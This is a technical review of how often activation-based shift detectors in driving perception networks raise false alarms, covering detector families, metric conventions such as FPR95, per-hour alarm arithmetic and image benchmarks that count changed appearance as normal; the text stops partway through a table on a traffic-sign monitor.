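# False-alarm rates of activation-based shift detectors on real driving data

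## Shift detectors, false alarms and alarms per driving hour

A shift detector is a software component that runs beside the neural network a car uses to find lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. It uses the network's internal values to judge whether the camera image looks unlike the images engineers used to train the network, and raises an alarm if it does. Such detectors are useful because these networks tend to work well on scenes that resemble their training data and less reliably elsewhere. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that nobody can compare the network's output with the truth while the car is driving, so any check for errors has to be indirect.

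Road scenes, however, constantly change in harmless ways. When lane markings are repainted, the sun is low or a new car model appears, the network's internal values shift even though it still detects everything it should. An alarm on such a frame distracts the driver, slows the car unnecessarily or prompts a call to a remote operator. Both the frequency of such alarms in real driving and the number a driver or fleet could tolerate have to be measured. Published figures are hard to compare because researchers define "false alarm" differently and divide by different totals.

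### From activations to an alarm

A neural network consists of layers of computing units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before by fixed weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The number that a unit produces for a given image is its activation, so a layer of 500 units turns every camera frame into a list of 500 numbers. Detectors often read a layer close to the output. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) states that units in such layers generally represent high-level features of the scene.

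Getting from these numbers to an alarm takes three steps. Engineers first run the training images through the finished network once more and fit a compact description of the activations. On the road, the detector then computes a novelty score S(x) for each new frame x, which is higher the worse the frame's activations fit that description. Finally it compares the score with a threshold λ:

alarm if S(x) ≥ λ; no alarm if S(x) < λ.

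*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering nearly 40 methods, gives this as the usual form of a detector. Some papers reverse the sign so that a high score means a familiar image, but this does not change the decision.

The families of detector differ mainly in the description they fit to the training activations, and the simplest description is a range of values. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a monitor that stores the lowest and highest activation of every unit over the whole training set and warns if any unit leaves its range on a new frame. Training images therefore never trigger it, but harmless new images can, and the chance of this rises as more units are monitored. If each of 100 units left its range on 0.3% of harmless frames, independently of the others, at least one would do so on 26% of frames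 (own arithmetic). Units in a real network are far from independent, which usually makes the combined rate lower. One variant in the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues warns only when more than a fixed number of units are out of range.

A coarser kind of monitor uses on-off patterns, recording a 1 for every unit with a positive activation and a 0 for the rest. It stores the patterns produced by correctly classified training images. The novelty score is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which a new pattern differs from the nearest stored one. The share of images flagged depends heavily on how many differing positions the monitor allows. In 2018 experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a monitor for stop signs in a German traffic-sign dataset flagged 32.92% of validation images when it required an exact match and 4.58% when it allowed three differing positions.

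Checking units one at a time misses combinations. Two units may always rise and fall together in training, so that a frame with one high and the other low is odd although each value is ordinary. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring how far a frame lies from the training average in units of the spread, and of the correlations, that the training data show. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit one mean μ_c for each class of object and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together. With f(x) as the list of activations, the novelty score is the distance to the nearest class:

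S(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The formula treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, but real activations may not have that shape. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested its features for this shape statistically, and they failed the test. Researchers are still developing this family of methods. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on a version that first rescales every activation vector to the same length.

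Sun and colleagues drop the assumption about shape. Their nearest-neighbour detector stores the rescaled activations of the training images and scores a new image by its distance to the k-th closest of them, with k set to 50 in their ten-class experiment. Density models estimate how densely the training data fill each region of activation space and treat images that fall in sparse regions as novel. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) fit two such models to road images. Gaussian mixtures add up several bell-shaped distributions, while normalising flows learn a reversible map from the data to a single standard distribution. The researchers take the activations from a separate general-purpose vision network because, they argue, the internals of a production driving network are often inaccessible.

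Every family of detectors needs a threshold λ, and the usual way of choosing it requires no examples of shifted images. For nearest neighbours, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold by choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate α, scoring all n reference images, sorting the scores from low to high and taking the one at position n(1 − α). With 10,000 images and α at 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th score, so 5% of the reference images lie above it by construction. The share of later frames above it depends on how closely they resemble the reference set. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of failure monitors for robots, found that one monitor had a false-alarm rate of 26.5%, although its threshold had been set for 5% on validation data.

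### Covariate, semantic and benign shift

Researchers call an image in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can write down the distribution of all road scenes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training images themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. Researchers therefore have to decide for each study which images go in each group.

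A covariate shift changes how scenes look while the classes of object stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes it as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, without a change in p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. The paper's example is a vision network trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. Rain, fog and a different camera also cause covariate shifts.

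A semantic shift introduces kinds of object that the network never learned to recognise, such as a deer when the network's classes are cars, lorries and people. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that also includes new attributes of known classes and unusual interactions between objects.

Neither term indicates whether a shift is harmful. A benign shift is a real change in the input that leaves perception good enough for safe driving, and a covariate shift may or may not be benign. Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by brightening the images given to a classifier. The classifier is right on 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. The images become steadily less like the training set, and no step marks the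 point where they become out-of-distribution. If a detector fired on every image at twice the brightness, about four in five alarms would be on images the classifier got right. Detectors are prone to such alarms because activations carry the appearance of a scene as well as its content.

Studies disagree on whether a change in appearance alone makes an image out-of-distribution. In their full-spectrum tests, Zhang and colleagues count images with a changed appearance as in-distribution, because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Keser and colleagues count real fog, rain, snow and night scenes as out-of-distribution. An alarm on a foggy street is therefore a false alarm under Zhang's protocol but a correct detection under Keser's.

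### What counts as a false alarm

A driving system's operational design domain is the roads, weather, light and speeds its developers designed it for. Cheng defines a false alarm as a warning the monitor gives while the vehicle is inside that domain and nothing unusual is happening.

Guérin and colleagues judge an alarm by the network's output. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it handles correctly, and they count an alarm as false if the input lies within that scope, however unfamiliar the input is. Dario and colleagues measure these false alarms with "availability cost", the share of safe inputs that the monitor wrongly rejects.

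Whoever has to act on an alarm will care instead about whether action was needed. *RESCUE* evaluates robot monitors by whether an intervention at the moment of the alarm would have been worthwhile, and does not treat conventional detection scores as a substitute for this criterion.

The same alarm can be false under one of these definitions and real under another. For example, a car is driving west on a dry motorway on a winter afternoon, with the sun just above the road. Its design domain covers clear weather at any hour of daylight. Glare washes out part of the image, the training set has few frames like it, and the detector fires. The network has outlined every vehicle on the car's own carriageway but missed a lorry on the other side of the central barrier. The alarm is false if judged by the design domain, which includes low sun in clear weather. It is real if judged by the network's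 output, because the network missed the lorry. It is false if judged by the need for a response, because the lorry could not have reached the car.

Small changes to the example can change one verdict at a time. If the developers had excluded direct glare from the design domain, the alarm would be correct by the first criterion, and the other two verdicts would stay the same. If the network had found the lorry as well, but the road ahead turned further into the sun and a prudent driver would have taken the wheel, the alarm would be false when judged by the output but justified when judged by the response.

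Design domains are often vague. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues note that developers frequently leave them incomplete and use the collected data instead of a written definition. The data can differ a good deal from the written domain. Dario and colleagues, working on cameras that find the runway for a landing aircraft, checked 12,212 synthetic training images against the written domain and found that only about 64% were inside it.

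Judging alarms by whether the network's output is correct is more definite but requires labels, and the result depends on how strict the test is. In the runway experiment, a single missing or extra box makes the whole image wrong, and a predicted box must overlap the true one by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while most applications use 0.5. A stricter test counts more images as wrong, so some false alarms become real ones even though the detector hasn't changed. Dario and colleagues still want every monitor that reads activations to be tested against output correctness, because an odd activation may come from an odd input or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two.

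The need for a response is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires judging what would have happened without one. It is also the one that matters for how many alarms people can tolerate. "False alarm" on its own therefore means an alarm on an input that needed no response. If a study used a narrower definition, that definition should be given with its numbers.

### AUROC and the two versions of FPR95

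Most papers on detectors report no false-alarm rate in the everyday sense. Their main figure is usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted image has a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

AUROC averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, but a car has to run with one. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, show how much this hides. They added a published detector to a network that classifies small photographs into ten classes, then tested it on two unrelated image sets. AUROC was a respectable 97.89% for scenes and 89.90% for house numbers. At a threshold where 5% of normal images raised an alarm, the detector missed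 11.40% of the scenes and 50.92% of the house numbers. Lowering the threshold cut the misses to 1.88% and 17.00%, but raised false alarms to 19.56% of normal images.

The other common figure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Whether it measures false alarms depends on which group counts as positive.

If normal images are the positives, the threshold accepts 95% of normal frames, so every detector has a 5% false-alarm rate. FPR95 is then the share of shifted images that the detector also accepts, which are the missed shifts. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector in the example above, uses this convention, as do Sun and colleagues, Keser and colleagues, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Lee and colleagues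 report the complement. In one test, their detector caught 90.9% of foreign images with 95% of normal images accepted, against 45.6% for the earlier method. FPR95 therefore fell from 54.4% to 9.1%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%.

When the shifted images are the positives, FPR95 is the share of normal images that the detector flags with its threshold set to catch 95% of the shifted ones. This is a true false-alarm rate, and Zhang and colleagues report it. *TRIM* (2026), on a monitor for three-dimensional object detection, reports false-alarm rates at several detection rates. Its strongest monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.239 when set to catch half of its targets and 0.759 when set to catch 95%. Such rates also depend on the choice of shifted images, because those images determine the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that benchmarks often pick a new threshold for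 each foreign dataset, which a deployed system cannot do.

An FPR95 of 10% can mean either that the detector flags 5% of normal frames and misses 10% of shifts, or that it flags 10% of normal frames and misses 5% of shifts. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers cite one another's results while switching between these two definitions without explanation. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers never state which definition they use.

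### From frames to driving hours

A per-frame false-alarm rate, the share of harmless frames on which the detector fires, becomes an hourly figure through one multiplication:

alarm frames per hour = 3,600 × frames per second × per-frame false-alarm rate.

The formula assumes that nearly all frames are harmless, which is a safe assumption for ordinary driving. The frame rate is less certain because many studies don't report it. In the 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues use 10 frames a second as a realistic example for a driving perception module. Figures marked "own arithmetic" assume that rate, or 36,000 frames an hour, unless the source gives its own.

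| Per-frame false-alarm rate | Alarm frames per hour | Average spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 2 seconds |
| 1% | 360 | 10 seconds |
| 0.1% | 36 | 100 seconds |
| about 0.003% | 1 | 1 hour |

*Own arithmetic, at 10 frames a second.*

The 5% false-alarm rate that researchers conventionally use would thus produce an alarm frame every two seconds of driving. Cheng, affiliated with a car-parts supplier, gives 1% as an example of a rate that is unacceptable for autonomous driving. To produce only one alarm frame an hour, a detector would need a false-alarm rate more than a thousand times lower than the conventional 5%. Observing a rate that low takes many hours of recording.

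One alarm can span many frames, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a detector that fires on one will probably fire on the next. If every frame were an independent draw, 1,800 alarm frames in an hour would fall into about 1,710 separate runs, almost all of them a single frame long (own arithmetic). Real glare lasts for seconds. If the same 1,800 frames come in runs of 40, or four seconds each, they make 45 alarm episodes, one every 80 seconds on average. An episode is a run of alarm frames close enough together in time to count as one event. The choice of how close they must be affects the episode count, so the count is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used.

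The run length matters as much as the per-frame rate. With runs of 40 frames, one episode an hour corresponds to a per-frame rate of 0.11%, about forty times the rate in the last row of the table. Two detectors with equal per-frame rates can differ widely in how often they disturb anyone, and readers cannot determine this difference from papers that report only the per-frame rate.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the length of the intervals counted. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) set an alarm threshold for a 5% target and obtained a false-alarm rate of 5.3% when counting short intervals and 10.0% when counting longer windows. The paper warns that neither figure is a rate per driving hour.

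Designers can also suppress short runs of alarm frames. *LSRE* (2025) uses a driving model's internal features to detect unsafe situations. In 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving, its classifier raised false alarms on 8.29% of frames. A filter with hysteresis, which requires stronger evidence to switch the alarm on or off than to leave it unchanged, reduced this to 0.98%. At 10 frames a second, that is a fall from about 2,980 false-alarm frames an hour to about 350 (own arithmetic). *CUSP* (2026), on off-road vehicles, adds up a risk score over time and raises the alarm when the total crosses a threshold set from normal driving at the same site.

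Such filters reduce false alarms but delay detection. At 10 frames per second, a rule that waits for ten alarm frames in a row delays the alarm by one second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres. The filters also do little to prevent false alarms from long benign shifts. They can ignore a brief flicker, but low sun can keep the score above the threshold for twenty minutes while the car drives west.

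What a driver or an operator can accept is best stated in episodes. The alarm budget is the largest number of false alarms per driving hour that whoever must respond can tolerate. Annoyance is one limit on it, and another comes from the rarity of real trouble. Suppose a harmful shift occurs once in 100 hours of driving, the detector catches every one, and it raises one false alarm an hour. After 100 hours the driver has had 100 false alarms and one real one, so about 1 alarm in 101 is real. In general, with h harmful shifts per hour, a share d of them detected and a false alarms per hour,

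share of alarms that are real = hd / (hd + a).

If a detector catches only half of the harmful shifts, the share of alarms caused by a harmful shift falls to 1 in 201. If it catches all of them but produces 45 false episodes an hour, as in the earlier example, the share is 1 in 4,501.

Detectors look much better in tests on still images, because errors are common in those tests. In the 2018 experiments of Cheng and colleagues on handwritten digits, the network had misclassified 31.66% of the images that the monitor flagged at its most tolerant setting. The network got 1.19% of all images wrong, or one in 84. A harmful shift that lasts four seconds and occurs once in 100 hours takes up one frame in 90,000 (own arithmetic). The digit monitor also flagged only 0.6% of images, so it caught only about 16% of the network's errors (own arithmetic). If the detector in the driving example caught every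 harmful shift, it could raise at most one false episode in 100 hours for at least half of its alarms to be real. With runs of 40 frames, that is a per-frame rate of about 0.001%.

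## Image benchmarks that count changed appearance as normal

Most published tests of shift detectors use still photographs and measure how well the novelty score separates ordinary test images from images in a different dataset. Neither set includes familiar things whose appearance has changed, so a good result doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a repainted road. Since 2022, several teams have run benchmarks that add such images and label them normal, and most detectors score far worse on these benchmarks. The images show digits, X-rays and everyday objects, but the cause of the false alarms also applies to driving networks.

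### What tuning rewards

Most detectors have adjustable settings, such as the layer to read or the number of neighbours to compare. Researchers usually try several settings on a mixture of normal and foreign images and keep the one that separates them best. Zhang and colleagues automate this search in OpenOOD v1.5 and keep the setting with the highest AUROC. They use separate validation images because several earlier papers had tuned their detectors on the test images.

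This procedure rewards a detector for reacting to any difference between the two collections, whatever its cause. The collections usually differ in camera, resolution, colour balance and background texture as well as in subject, and those differences affect every image. A detector tuned to tell street scenes from a library of animal photographs can therefore do well by reacting to the camera. Tuning on artificial corruptions rewards reactions to appearance more directly. If the shifted examples are street images with added blur or brightness, tuning selects the setting that reacts most strongly to blur and brightness, and the detector will later react to low sun as well.

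Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that a detector can score well on an out-of-distribution test while almost ignoring what the images depict. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and kept only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in its first layer. These statistics summarise an image's style and contain very little information about which digit it shows. A density model of them reached an AUROC of 99.79% against printed letters and 99.94% against pictures of clothing, higher than any established detector in the comparison.

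Tuning a detector on one out-of-distribution dataset also transfers poorly to another. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) selected the 32 directions in activation space along which the Mahalanobis distance best detected one set of new classes. Detection of that set improved, but detection of textures and wildlife photographs became much worse. Engineers who don't know which shifts a car will encounter cannot choose the right directions in advance.

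### Restyled digits and X-rays

Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed an alternative called full-spectrum detection. It divides images into four groups: ordinary test images, known classes with a changed appearance, new classes that resemble the training images, and new classes that look very different. A detector should accept the first two groups and flag the others.

The digit network's normal test set combined the 10,000 ordinary test images with 26,032 photographed house numbers and 9,298 digits from another handwriting collection. The simplest detector tested, maximum softmax probability (MSP), treats low confidence in the network's top class as a sign of novelty. Including the added digits lowered its AUROC from 88.77% to 32.54% against letters and from 99.44% to 39.71% against clothing. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector usually gives normal images higher novelty scores than novel ones.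 Against letters, the normal digit had the higher score in about two out of three pairs.

The Mahalanobis detector did better, scoring 79.10% on letters and 60.42% on clothing, but the researchers had tuned it on 1,000 of the letter images and none of the clothing images.

A medical version of the test is closer to the case of a car leaving the city where engineers collected its training data. The network learned to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one Spanish image bank, and the normal group also included chest X-rays from two other sources. MSP's AUROC was 11.31% against CT scans and 32.08% against X-rays of bones. The two other sources supplied only 375 images, so the exact values are less certain than those for the digits. The failure was milder on small photographs of ten kinds of object, where AUROCs were about 70% to 73% against similar-looking new classes.

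One objection to the digit test is that it counts restyled images as normal even when the network misclassifies them. These images make up 78% of the normal group (own arithmetic). A network that has processed only handwritten digits on a plain background may well misclassify a photographed house number. In that case, some of the alarms that the benchmark counts as false would be justified, because the network's output is wrong.

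Yang, Zhou and Liu also tried to remove the influence of appearance. They assumed that the probability of an image's activations is the product of a part due to content and a part due to style. Dividing the whole by the style part, which they estimated from the first-layer statistics, leaves the content:

log p(content) = log p(all activations) − log p(style).

In the full-spectrum test, this raised the AUROC against letters to 96.74%. In the ordinary test, where no restyled digits count as normal, the same method reached only 77.26% against textures, while MSP reached 99.34%. When foreign images look different from normal ones, a detector that ignores appearance discards useful evidence and misses some of them.

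### The same test on many detectors

Digits are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They added three groups to the normal images: photographs with artificial corruptions, drawn evenly from 15 types at five severities; artistic and other restyled renderings of known classes; and new photographs collected by the original procedure. They kept the same foreign images, so any fall in AUROC came from the added normal images.

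For most detectors, AUROC against the harder foreign images fell by more than ten percentage points. MSP dropped from 76.02% to 60.79%. MOS, which first sorts classes into broader groups, was the most stable, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%. Training the classifier on deliberately altered images helped but did not restore the original level. One such method, AugMix, raised the SHE detector's AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66%.

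The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.18% on the ordinary test images to 54.35% when the altered ones were included, so it was wrong on nearly half of the images that the benchmark counts as normal. Zhang and colleagues still count an alarm on any of these images as a mistake. For a car, whether the network recognised the object matters more than whether the benchmark counts the image as normal.

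### Separating new classes from new appearance

A fall in AUROC shows that restyled images disturb detectors, but not how that effect compares with the effect of new classes. A fair comparison needs images of new classes that otherwise look like the training images. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built such a collection from the larger database that ImageNet-1K comes from. They removed every class that contained or fell under an ImageNet-1K class. They also removed all living things, because these are classified inconsistently in the database. They then spent 20 hours selecting classes by eye and six more removing mislabelled images, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

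They tested nine detectors on 13 networks, and the table gives average AUROC for five of the detectors. ViM combines activations with class scores, and ASH-B prunes the activations before computing its score. In the first three columns, a detector should give the new classes the higher novelty score. In the last column, it should flag every image that the network gets wrong, including all images of new classes, which count as wrong by definition.

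| Detector | Ordinary photographs v. new classes | Restyled known classes v. new classes | Sketches of known classes v. new classes | Finding errors among restyled images and new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% | 76.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 58.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 36.9% | 26.3% | 52.7% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% | 67.1% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% | 71.7% |

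*Average AUROC over 13 networks, from Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky.*

All nine detectors scored below 50% in the second and third columns. The nearest-neighbour detector gave a sketch of a known object a higher novelty score than a photograph of an unknown one in roughly three out of four pairs. In the first column, which uses ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B was 0.3 points behind MSP. It had been 5.5 points ahead on a collection from another source, so most of its apparent gain had come from differences between the sources.

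Sketches are a bigger change than those usually seen on the road, so the team also compared restyled images with images of new classes that were equally far from the training photographs, as measured by a separate network. ViM and two other recent detectors still reacted more to the changed style than to the new classes.

A photograph of an ostrich illustrates the kind of alarm that matters in driving. The network recognised the bird with almost 100% confidence, and ViM scored the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. When the researchers zoomed in, the network's confidence was still 98%, but ViM scored the photograph as more familiar than only 61.6% of those images. Any threshold that catches two-thirds of the new-class images would therefore also flag the zoomed-in ostrich, although neither the label nor the network's answer had changed.

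The sensitivity does not depend on training. A network with random weights has learned nothing that would make one image more familiar than another, so every AUROC should be close to 50%. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found AUROCs close to 50% for the new classes, but blurred images still scored as novel and noisy ones as familiar, because blur and noise change the size of the activations whatever the weights are.

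### Work since 2025

Recent papers have kept the full-spectrum test and made it harder. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a variant of ASH still scores highest on this test, ahead of the paper's own method. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a version in which every normal image has a changed appearance and the foreign images differ only in class, so a detector that relies on appearance would rank the normal images as more foreign than the foreign ones. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector depends on the kind of normal images, so a high rank on everyday photographs is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on road images.

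Another approach is to let the detector adapt as conditions change. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* that a change in weather affects familiar and unfamiliar objects alike. They applied the same strong corruptions to both groups and found that detectors with fixed statistics from the training data, including Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour methods, fell to an AUROC of about 50%. Their method, DART, keeps two running averages of recent activations, one for images it classifies as familiar and one for the rest, and scores each image by its relative distance to the two. On the ImageNet tests with corruptions, it beat the earlier detectors by at least 9.04 points.

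In the main tests of DART, half of the images in each batch were foreign, but ordinary driving may go on for hours without a new kind of object. DART sorts images into two groups using the threshold that best divides each batch, so it will split even a batch that shows only ordinary road. The second average could then come to represent frames with harmless shadows. The corruptions were also synthetic, so the result supports the idea of tracking the weather but doesn't give a false-alarm rate for a car.

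### How a tiny change can set off an alarm

The arithmetic of the Mahalanobis distance shows why a detector can fire when the network's answer stays the same. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the squared distance as a sum over uncorrelated directions in activation space:

squared distance = y₁²/v₁ + y₂²/v₂ + … + yₙ²/vₙ.

Here yᵢ is the frame's distance from the training average along direction i, and vᵢ is the variance of the training images along that direction. Dividing by the variance makes the score most sensitive along the directions where the training images varied least.

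Suppose there are ten directions and the activations follow a bell-shaped distribution. On normal frames, each direction contributes 1 on average to the squared distance, so the expected total is 10, and 95% of frames fall below about 18.3. If a harmless change moves the activations by 0.5 along a direction whose training variance is 0.01, it adds 0.5²/0.01 = 25 and raises the expected squared distance to 35. A detector with its threshold at 18.3 then fires on about 19 frames in 20 instead of one in 20. At 10 frames a second, that is about 34,000 alarm frames an hour, up from 1,800 (own arithmetic). The same movement along a direction with a variance of 4 would add only 0.06.

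A real layer has more directions, so movement along any one of them has less effect. With 500 directions, the 95% threshold is about 553, and the same single movement raises the alarm rate from 5% to only about 20% (own arithmetic). But a change in light or camera tends to move many directions together. Ten such movements would add 250 and put almost every frame over the threshold.

A shift in activations may barely change the network's output. If the last layer's weight along the affected direction is 0.02, a movement of 0.5 changes a class score by 0.01, which is rarely enough to change the predicted class.

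Kamoi and Kobayashi found that a detector relied mainly on directions in the activations that the classifier barely used. Their classifier recognised ten kinds of object and had 512 activations in its final feature layer. With only the nine directions of largest variance, it was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. With the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, when guessing would give 10%. Those 503 directions were nevertheless better than the leading nine at detecting photographs of house numbers as foreign, with an AUROC of 94.05% against 88.09%. The full distance, which uses all 512, reached 93.92%. The experiment doesn't measure false alarms, because house numbers are not a harmless change.

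### Repainted markings, low sun and a new car model

The same reasoning gives predictions for the road. They remain inferences, because none of the image benchmarks isolates these three changes in driving.

Fresh lane paint is brighter than worn paint and has sharper edges. Units that respond to edges and contrast will produce larger values along the whole line, and if the training roads had mostly faded markings, some of these values will exceed any produced by the training data. A lane-finding network depends mainly on the position of the edge, which new paint leaves unchanged or makes easier to detect, so its estimate can stay the same or improve while the novelty score rises. But if the road crew moved the lane and the old line still shows, the estimate may jump between the two lines.

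Low sun affects much more of the image. It brightens some regions, casts long shadows across others and reduces contrast near the sun, so the average and spread of many early channels shift together. This adds many terms to the Mahalanobis sum at once. Vehicles whose outlines remain visible can still produce the same late-layer pattern and the same boxes. But of the three changes, this one is the most likely to cause real errors, because glare can remove the outlines.

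A new car model looks different, but the lighting and road surface stay the same. The activations that change are mostly in later layers, where units respond to parts such as headlamps and windscreens, and only in the part of the image that the car occupies. A detector that averages over the whole frame may miss the change, while one that scores each detected object separately may raise an alarm every time the new model appears. The network still outputs "car" if the wheels, outline and position on the road are enough for that label.

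Whether this last alarm is false depends on how the developers defined their classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky illustrate the problem with a classifier for dogs and vehicles. A cat is a new class, but the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is only an unusual animal. Similarly, a new saloon is only a car with an unfamiliar shape. Lee, Yang and colleagues give an unseen vehicle type as their example of a plausible foreign object in driving, and a three-wheeled delivery pod would naturally count as one.

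In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of light on still images in a controlled experiment. They displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed them about 202,000 times, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with many camera settings. Although the subject of each picture stayed the same, the novelty scores spread over the whole range between those of ordinary images and those of new classes, so neither "normal" nor "foreign" fitted all the pictures.

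The camera settings determined how much the change in light reduced accuracy. With automatic exposure, ResNet-50, a standard network, classified 34.4% of the images correctly with the lamps on and 30.0% with them off. With the best manual settings, it classified 79.0% and 78.5% correctly, compared with 86.3% of the original files. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a screen is a poor substitute for solid objects in sunlight. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) repeats the test with 192,000 images of objects that don't emit light, under a wider range of lighting. Experiments with a race-track vehicle have also varied the light around a moving camera.

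### Should a changed appearance count as normal?

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) reject the premise of the full-spectrum test in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* They argue that changes in lighting, camera or sensor quality are worth detecting in themselves, because networks fail under them without any outward sign. Such a change can also reveal a faulty sensor. Their detector splits each image into a blurred version and its fine detail, and learns which detail normally accompanies which blurred version. It needs only the image, not access to the network that does the driving task.

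They also criticise judging each image by whether a particular network handles it. The rules for rejection would then differ between networks, even on the same data, and a developer who wants to monitor the camera may have no reliable network to judge by. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats changed appearance as something detectors should catch, since it can make a network unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives detectors credit for flagging corrupted, restyled and re-photographed images, though Zhang and colleagues count corrupted and restyled images as normal.

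*COOkeD* (2025), by contrast, counts images of known classes with a changed appearance as normal because the classifier ought to handle them. Li and colleagues add that engineers build and train networks to give the same answer under mild changes of appearance. They argue that using the network's predictions to detect such changes works against that design, and that it is often better to make the network handle noisy images or images from a different hospital.

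The disagreement is partly about who receives the alarm. An engineer looking for a dirty lens or collecting new training data can use an alarm on any change of appearance. A driver needs an alarm only if the change is likely to cause trouble, and that likelihood varies widely. If a detector had flagged every picture that Baek and colleagues took with the lamps off, 78.5% of its alarms would have been on images that ResNet-50 classified correctly at the best camera settings, and 30.0% with automatic exposure (own arithmetic).

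Changed appearance is therefore worth watching for, because it often precedes errors, but that is a weak reason to send every detection to the driver. A detector would have to pick out the changes that lead to errors, and detectors that measure distance in activation space do this badly. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky scored detectors on finding errors among corrupted photographs and new classes, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 57.1% and the nearest-neighbour detector 51.9%, barely better than guessing. MSP, which uses only the network's confidence in its own answer, reached 80.8%.

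## A race-track vehicle: value-range monitors and small changes of light

The image benchmarks suggest that a change of light alone can set off a detector. Cheng ran into this problem in 2020, when a monitor on a vehicle moving around a physical race track raised false alarms. The monitor belonged to the same family as the 2018 on-off pattern monitor.

### On-off patterns on traffic signs

Cheng and colleagues designed the 2018 monitor for classifiers, with a separate record of on-off patterns for each class. They stored the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that tests one unit at a time and merges branches with the same outcome. Looking up a new pattern takes at most one step per unit, however many patterns the diagram contains.

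Loosening the monitor also takes little computation with the diagram. Suppose the only stored pattern is 001. Ignoring the first position admits 101, ignoring the second admits 011, and ignoring the third admits 000. These four patterns are all those within a Hamming distance of one from 001, and each repetition of the operation extends the distance by one. With 21 units, allowing a distance of three expands one stored pattern to 1,562 of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns (own arithmetic).

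Such diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units. In larger layers, the team monitored only the units that most influenced the class score, measured by how much the score changes when a unit's activation changes slightly. This probably also prevents some harmless alarms, because units that hardly affect the score can no longer trigger them.

In the traffic-sign experiment, the team monitored a quarter of the 84 units in one layer, and only for the stop sign.

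| Differing positions allowed | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified | Images flagged although correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 29.6% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 2.1% |

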